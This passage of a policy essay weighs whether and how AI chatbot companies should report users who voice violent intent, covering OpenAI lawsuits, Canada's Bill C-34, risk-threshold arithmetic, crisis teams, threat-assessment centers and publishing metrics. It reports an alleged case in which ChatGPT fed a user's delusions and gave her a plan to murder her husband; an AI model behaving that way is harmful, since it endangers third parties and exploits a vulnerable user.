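If the safety team did make that recommendation, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. It has made that argument in another case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no legal duty to warn anyone.

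Some of the claims don't depend on a duty to warn. A North Carolina suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him. A court could hold OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT did without deciding whether the company must report its users, so even if the families win, their cases may not settle that question.

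If a court holds OpenAI liable because its staff read the chats and did nothing, other companies might also decide that it is safer not to read their users' chats. Federal law on child exploitation leaves a similar gap, because companies must report the material they find but don't have to look for it.

### What Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), in June 2026. The bill would cover chatbots that have many users or that the cabinet considers a significant risk. It exempts private messages between people on social media, but not chats with a chatbot.

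| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Must a company search chats for harmful content? | No |
| What must a chatbot do if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone? | Stop immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available |
| Must the company tell the police? | The chatbot duties don't include this, but a new Digital Safety Commission must issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) |
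| What must the company disclose? | Its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", how many notifications it made, and to which agencies |

The guidelines would concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That is a much lower bar than OpenAI's old test of "credible and imminent planning", because it requires only suspicion of a risk, and the violence doesn't have to be imminent. On a literal reading, it could cover a large share of the violent messages that reviewers can't explain. But the commission would decide which of these cases companies should report, and would have to take privacy, equality and freedom of expression into account.

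Guidelines don't create a legal duty, but the bill also lets regulations require further measures when a user expresses an intention to kill, so a future government might be able to make reporting mandatory without a new law. The minister's Charter statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), acknowledges that the bill engages freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable search. Requiring companies to pass private chats to the police would probably raise stronger concerns about both.

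The disclosure rules could be very useful because companies would have to publish their safety plans, which would let Canadians compare how often different chatbot companies notify the police. The public version would leave out the circumstances of each case, but the commission would see them. But the bill doesn't require disclosure of what the police found, so the commission might not learn how many notifications were right.

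None of this will happen soon. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that, as of December 5, 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. Much of the debate has been about banning social media accounts for children under 16. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticizes the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. He quotes a Conservative member of Parliament who said that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. The guidelines on notifying the police might therefore not exist until 2028.

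The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. In September, Attorney General Niki Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies would face "a clear line to accountability". According to The Canadian Press, the justice minister's office replied that criminal law is "technology-neutral" and already applies to tech companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also thinks existing offenses and Bill C-34 would be enough.

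Diab's argument is stronger for a chatbot that encourages violence than for a company that doesn't report a user. Counseling someone to commit a crime is already an offense in Canada, but failing to report someone else's plan generally isn't.

### The case for a mandatory rule

The best argument for a legal duty is that an AI company has reasons not to report. A referral may reveal what its chatbot said and may frighten away other customers. A legal duty would give employees who want to report a user a strong argument against an executive who doesn't want to. It would also apply to companies that have published no policy.

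OpenAI has admitted that it should have reported the Tumbler Ridge account, so leaving the decision to companies has failed at least once. But a legal duty to report only imminent threats might not have helped, because the attack came eight months later. A law meant to prevent such cases would therefore also need a lower threshold, which is a separate choice from whether to make reporting mandatory. A law could require companies to report a user only when a reviewer has found a detailed plan against a named person, as in Darren Zhou's case. This would add few needless reports but miss many dangerous people.

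The worry that people will stop writing is a weaker objection to this kind of narrow duty than it may seem. Suppose that 100 users a year tell a chatbot about an attack they intend to carry out, and the company reports 40 of them. If a new law raised the share reported to 80 percent, more than half of the 100 would have to stop writing for the police to hear about fewer than 40. None of the evidence suggests that so many would. The greater harm would probably be to people who were never going to attack anyone, such as a man who is ashamed of his violent thoughts and no longer dares to ask a chatbot where to get help.

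### Why companies would report too much

Civil liberties advocates have a stronger argument about over-reporting. Suppose a law fines a company $10 million for each attacker it fails to report, and each report costs the company $100. The company then saves money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking someone, because it doesn't pay for the needless police visits.

New York's experience shows how many reports a broad duty can produce. Since 2013, the state has required mental health professionals to report patients who are likely to seriously harm themselves or others. By October 2014, these reports had put about 34,500 people on a list of those barred from having guns, according to the New York Times, and fewer than 300 of them had a gun permit. Some reports of people without permits were still justified, since some of those people were at risk of suicide and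 most rifles in the state need no permit. But unlike these professionals, AI companies would be reporting people they had never met.

| | Therapist | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| People served | Perhaps a few dozen at a time | Up to hundreds of millions |
| Information | The person's history, manner and answers to questions | Mostly what the person typed |
| Options besides the police | Change the treatment, see the person more often, arrange a hospital evaluation | End the chat, restrict the account, suggest a hotline |
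| How people learn the limits of privacy | Usually from the therapist, at the start | Usually from a policy that few people read |

A therapist's duty applies to a small group of people the therapist knows. The same duty would force an AI company to judge far more people with far less information. The company does have the advantage of an exact record of what the person wrote, while a therapist must rely on memory and notes.

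Even therapists' legal duties can encourage an inadequate response. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* points out that a warning alone always satisfies the duty, even if the therapist does nothing else to make the patient less dangerous. An AI company could similarly meet a duty to report by sending the police a vague summary and closing the account. A law could instead require the company to have trained staff review serious flags by a deadline, record their reasons and send the police the full exchange when they make a referral. An inspector could check whether the company met these requirements without knowing who would have become violent.

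## Whom should a chat-based system tell, and at what level of risk?

A law can require an AI company to review serious flags by a deadline, but the reviewer still has to decide whether to tell anyone and whom to tell. The two decisions depend on each other, because a risk too small to justify a police visit may still justify a call from a counselor.

### How likely does violence have to be?

Doctors often have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before treatment does more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains the formula, which also applies to the risk of violence.

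Suppose p is the probability that a flagged person will commit violence if nobody intervenes. B is the net benefit of intervening if the person is dangerous, and H is the harm of intervening if the person is harmless. On average, intervening does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. This is the same as intervening when:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If a needless police visit does 1 unit of harm and a needed one does 20 units of good, the company should call the police when the probability of violence is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 percent. If a call from a counselor does a tenth as much harm and works just as well, it is worth making when the probability is above 0.1 ÷ 20.1, or about 0.5 percent.

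But a counselor can't search a house or take away a gun, so a call will often work less well. The table shows how this changes the answer for a company that can choose only one of the two responses.

| Good done by a needed call, compared with a needed police visit | A call beats doing nothing above | A police visit beats a call above |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5% | Never |
| Half | 1.0% | 8.3% |
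| A quarter | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| A tenth | 4.8% | 4.8% |

If the call does a quarter as much good as notifying the police, the company should do nothing when the risk is below 2 percent, arrange a call when it is between 2 and about 6 percent, and notify the police when it is higher. If the call does only a tenth as much good, it is never the best choice, even though it is much gentler.

A call can also be worth making for what the counselor learns. Suppose a company has flagged 1,000 people, each with a 2 percent chance of committing violence. Sending the police to all of them would do 400 units of good in the 20 dangerous cases and 980 units of harm in the others, a net loss of 580. Suppose instead that a counselor calls everyone first and clears 90 percent of the harmless people, but wrongly clears 4 of the 20 dangerous ones. The police then visit 16 dangerous people and 98 harmless ones,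 which does 320 units of good and 98 of harm. The calls themselves do another 98 units of harm, which leaves a net gain of 124 even if no call directly prevents violence.

Nobody knows the real values of H and B, but any threshold implies a view about them. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats at a 5 percent risk implicitly considers an untreated disease 19 times worse than a needless treatment. Similarly, a company that calls the police only when violence is more likely than not treats a needless visit as just as bad as failing to stop an attack. OpenAI hasn't put a number on "imminent and credible risk", so outsiders can't tell what tradeoff it's making.

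Psychiatrists have applied this reasoning to violence. In *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*, Whiting, Mallett and colleagues (2023) tested a risk calculator called OxMIV on the records of 1,145 people who had come to English clinics for early psychosis. Within a year, 131 of them were violent. The researchers used a cutoff of 10 percent, which treats missing a violent patient as nine times worse than intervening needlessly. OxMIV identified 71 percent of the violent patients, while clinicians had identified 40 percent. It found about 41 more violent patients than the clinicians did, but it also wrongly flagged roughly 230 more who were not violent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to those 230 people. Whiting and colleagues suggest using such tools to decide who gets "non-harmful interventions". An offer of treatment for drug misuse might qualify, but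 a police visit would not.

In medicine, the same patient usually gets both the benefit and the harm of a treatment, and can refuse it, whereas after a referral the flagged person bears the harm and somebody else gets most of the benefit. If everyone the police visited had a 5 percent risk of hurting someone, about 19 of every 20 would have hurt nobody. That is a reason to require a higher probability before anyone uses force, and to prefer responses that also help harmless people.

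But a planned murder is surely more than 20 times as bad as a needless visit, which lowers the threshold. If B were 1,200, the threshold would be 0.08 percent, low enough to send the police to all 900,000 people flagged in the earlier screening example. Police couldn't visit that many people, and their visits to the real attackers would be delayed along with the rest. Each extra report does more harm as the number of reports grows, so a company has to set its threshold for all its users together.

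### The user, a parent or a friend

The easiest person to contact is the user. The chatbot can ask what he meant and suggest a crisis line, and nobody else has to learn what he wrote. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, describes a similar effort to interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help. Researchers at the University of Tasmania reported in 2024 that searches for child sexual abuse material on Pornhub fell in Britain while the site showed searchers a warning and a chatbot, though some of those people may have searched elsewhere.

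Nobody seems to have published a similar test for threats of violence. If the chatbot asks the user a question, it will probably find that many apparent threats are jokes or stories, but it will also warn a user who is planning an attack that somebody may be watching. If a user has named a target and has a gun, a reviewer should contact the police before the chatbot asks anything.

Parents can lock up a gun, and schools often contact them. HealthDay (2024) reports that after one statewide school tip line received tips about firearms, staff notified parents in 39 percent of cases and police made welfare checks in 16 percent.

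But a parent may also be part of the danger. In an earlier example, Paul's mother said she might buy him a gun. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a more extreme case in Brazil. OpenAI reported a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which passed the case to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police accused him of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. If a teenager wrote angrily to a chatbot about a dangerous father, an automatic alert could go to the person the teenager feared.

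A reviewer should read the chat for signs of abuse before alerting a parent. Teenagers could name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counselor. A reviewer should also read the chat before alerting an adult user's trusted contact, who may be the target of the violence or the person encouraging it.

### Crisis lines and mobile teams

The best evidence that a phone call can help comes from suicide prevention. Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied emergency departments for veterans where staff wrote a safety plan with each suicidal patient and called at least twice afterward. Over six months, 3.0 percent of these patients showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3 percent at hospitals that provided usual care. The study was not randomized. The patients had also already met staff in person, so a call to a stranger about a violent message may work less well.

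Mobile crisis teams visit people in distress, usually without police. Denver's program sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic. Dee and Pyne (2022) found a 34 percent drop in reports of minor crimes in the areas it served, but no detectable change in violent crime. The team doesn't take calls that involve weapons or violence, so it would be unsuitable for many of the users an AI company worries about most.

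Other places send a clinician along with a police officer, but the evidence on whether this reduces hospitalizations is mixed. *Optimal Care Pathways for People in Suicidal Crisis* cites an earlier review in which psychiatric hospitalizations fell in three studies and rose in three others. In another study, police said they had intended to take 82 percent of people to the hospital, but with a clinician present they took only 23 percent. If the officers' statements were accurate, the clinicians prevented many hospital trips, which could be a benefit given the apparent harm to borderline patients in Pittsburgh.

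Researchers know much less about longer-term outcomes. *The crime, mental health, and economic impacts of prearrest diversion* found only two usable studies of them. Crisis teams are also local, so a company would have to know where the user is and which team covers that address.

### Police and psychiatrists in one office

Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre (FTAC) may be the best model for an alternative to an ordinary police force. Its police officers and National Health Service staff work together on people who stalk, harass or threaten public figures. Many of these people are seriously ill and have dropped out of treatment, and the center tries to get them back into care. In an early group of 100 cases of moderate or high concern, 86 people had a psychotic illness, and local services admitted 57 to a hospital after the center intervened.

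Barry-Walsh, James and Mullen (2020), in *Fixated Threat Assessment Centers*, call it a "hopeless task" to identify which people will commit serious violence. The centers instead try to help the whole group from which attackers come. This changes the threshold because, if the help also benefits a harmless person, H is below zero and offering it is worthwhile at any risk of violence. But the argument is much stronger for an appointment with a psychiatrist than for a hospital stay against the person's will.

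*Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment* (James and Farnham, 2016) compared 100 people's behavior before and after FTAC intervened. Over periods of one and two years, there were fewer concerning messages and approaches, and fewer police stops and call-outs. The results were mostly similar whether or not people were compulsorily hospitalized, so confinement probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the study had no control group, and people usually come to the center's attention when their behavior is at its worst. James and Farnham had also both worked at the center.

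Psychiatric News reports similar results from another before-and-after comparison of 448 clients in Victoria, British Columbia, whose treatment teams include police. After joining the teams, the clients had fewer encounters with the police, and those with a history of violence had fewer violent incidents.

*Liberty or life* reports that New Zealand's version of the center has handled more than 700 referrals, about half of them concerning people with a psychotic illness. Several countries have extended the model to people who might attack alone because of a grievance. The model seems well suited to a user who believes an AI company killed his girlfriend, but less suited to Darren Zhou, whose known problem was that he would not leave a woman alone. The United States has no national health service, so an American center would have to find each person's doctors among many separate providers.

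### How a school tip line sorts reports

Thirty-four American states have statewide school tip lines, and their staff already do much of what a chat company needs. *Bullying, Suicide, Substance Use, and Mass Harm* (Thulin, Goodrum and colleagues, 2026) describes North Carolina's Say Something system. A student sends a tip by app, website or phone. Crisis counselors read it and can ask the student questions in an encrypted chat. If they think lives are in danger, they alert emergency responders. Otherwise, they send the tip to the school to handle during working hours. Whoever receives the tip investigates it, and staff record what happened before closing the case.

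An AI company could report a concern to such a system, just as a friend could. If a reviewer knew that Owen attended a participating school, the company could send his message to the counselors, who could ask what else he had written and then alert the school. Staff there could talk to his friend and his coach that afternoon. The main obstacle is that the company often won't know which school a user attends.

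The researchers also read a random sample of tips and found that 32 percent of the relevant ones described more than one problem. These tips were more likely to need emergency responders. A company that uses one filter for suicide and another for violence should therefore send both flags to the same reviewer.

There is some experimental evidence that tip lines work. The US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs describes a randomized trial in Miami in which students at schools with the Say Something system experienced 13.5 percent fewer violent incidents. The trial was fairly small, with over 700 students in 19 middle schools. The program also trains students to recognize warning signs, and the trial can't separate the effect of the training from that of the counselors.

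The claims about averted shootings are weaker. Sandy Hook Promise, the nonprofit that operates the system, says it averted six planned school attacks and 109 imminent suicides during the roughly four-year study, according to the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Anonymous tip line flags thousands of firearm threats in schools*. Nobody can know how many of the six attacks would otherwise have happened. Three of the five researchers on the study, Thulin, French and colleagues' *Firearm-Related Tips in a Statewide School Anonymous Reporting System*, list the nonprofit among their affiliations.

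### What a ban gives up

Banning a user is a form of exclusion, like dismissing an employee, and it means the company can no longer monitor them. Companies presumably ban the users they consider most dangerous, who are also the ones who most need monitoring.

Before closing an account over violence, a reviewer should decide who will follow up. If nobody will, restricting the account may be better. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans a step toward this by making ChatGPT more cautious about giving information that could help someone do harm to users whose recent chats contain warning signs. The company could also have people review those accounts more closely. OpenAI may also pause accounts temporarily, which gives a user some reason to wait instead of opening a new one, though the company sees no activity on the account during the pause.

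Restriction is the wrong choice if the chatbot keeps reinforcing the user's fixation or if the user finds ways around the limits. Restriction also involves reading the private messages of someone who may be harmless, so reviewers should set an end date and close the case if they find nothing new.

Banned users can appeal, which gives the company a rare chance to talk to them. A trained person could ask what the messages meant, as a school threat assessment team would. OpenAI says only that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome".

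### Who should decide?

A language model can read a flagged chat within seconds, at any hour, so a message like Owen's wouldn't have to wait until after Friday. But a model that misreads one kind of joke may misread it for every user who makes it, and people can try different wordings until one gets past the model. On its own, a model should take only steps that are easy to undo, such as asking a question, ending a chat or moving a case to the front of the queue.

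A human reviewer can take responsibility for a decision and notice facts that don't fit the usual categories, but reviewers get tired, and some are stricter than others. The clinicians in the OxMIV study had met their patients, yet they missed 60 percent of those who became violent. A reviewer who has only a chat log should at least use a structured checklist and get a second opinion before dismissing a serious case.

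A team inside the company can provide that opinion. In a review presented at the National Academies workshop, Hendrix looked for teams with members from several professions that met regularly and tracked their cases, all highly recommended practices. OpenAI already consults mental health and behavioral experts on difficult cases. But an in-house team works for a company whose reputation may suffer from a report, or which may itself be the target, as Anthropic was. Executives should not be able to overrule a team that wants to make a referral.

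The best long-term option is probably an outside team that several companies share. It could notice that three companies had flagged the same person in a month, build lasting contacts with police and schools, and decide without worrying about any one company's reputation. FTAC and the tip lines show that people from different professions can work together to sort reports of possible threats, although nobody has tested this with chats.

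A shared team would have serious drawbacks too. It would hold a file of disturbing private messages, many from people who would never hurt anyone, and sending cases to it would take time. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act might require users' consent before a company could share chats with a private team. A government team would face constitutional limits on searches. In 2016, a federal appeals court applied those limits to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation reports, which had opened emails that the internet company had not opened.

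One way to divide the work is:

| What the chat contains | Whom to tell first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Violent anger, with no target or plan | The user | A model |
| A teenager's growing fixation on violence, with no sign of danger at home | A parent or school tip line | A trained reviewer |
| A serious threat against an identifiable person, with no sign that it will happen soon | The shared team, which could also warn the target | The company's own team |
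| An identifiable target, a weapon and a date within days | The police | Any trained reviewer, immediately |

Until a shared team exists, the third kind of case would have to go to the police or a center like FTAC. Owen's message does not fit any one row, because it gives a day but no target. The chatbot should ask who "they" are, and a reviewer should read the chat the same day whatever he answers.

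### What to record and publish

A company can't learn whether its referrals help unless it finds out what happened afterward. Five measures would be especially useful, though each could mislead if published alone.

| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What police or others found and did, and any violence in the next year | A quiet year may mean that the person was harmless or that the referral worked |
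| Near misses | Attacks that somebody stopped, and attackers whose flags a reviewer had dismissed | Companies may look only at cases in the news |
| Errors by group | Wrong flags, bans and referrals for different groups of users | Small numbers can create gaps by chance |
| Appeals | How many users appeal, and how many win | Many wrongly banned users may never appeal |
| Speed | Time from the message to the report | An average can hide a few very slow cases |

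Researchers already use a database of averted school attacks, described in *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings*, to look for what prevented them. AI companies could contribute similar cases. After every mass attack, they should also check whether the attacker had an account and tell a regulator either way. Otherwise, the public will hear mainly about attackers who wrote something alarming, and nobody will know how many did not.

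Outside experts could estimate how often reviewers make mistakes by rereading a random sample of reported and dismissed cases without knowing what the reviewers decided. People can't appeal a mistaken referral they never learn about, so once the police close a case, the company should tell the person that it reported them, unless this would endanger someone.

Companies should measure response time from when the user sends the message. If they measured it from when a reviewer opened the flag, a company with a week-long queue could report responding within an hour. They should publish the time for the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median.

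The number of referrals alone is a poor measure of safety. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm* warns that reports may rise after a school launches a trusted reporting system because staff are detecting more problems, not because violence is getting worse. An AI company's referrals could rise for the same reason when it improves its filter.

OpenAI has promised much less for its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027. According to Rijo, the report will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence, and will include policy changes, anonymized examples and "relevant data". OpenAI hasn't said what that data will be, so it hasn't committed to any of the five measures. The examples may include near misses, but OpenAI will choose which examples to publish.

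Examples chosen by OpenAI aren't enough to show that its referrals work. In its October announcement, OpenAI wrote that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news stories. One was about the Brazilian farmer, who left custody on August 13 after 54 days. Police must have detained him in June, so his case can't be one of the 200 referrals from July to September. His lawyer also says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A count of what police found in all 200 cases would be much better evidence, and OpenAI could publish it without identifying anyone.
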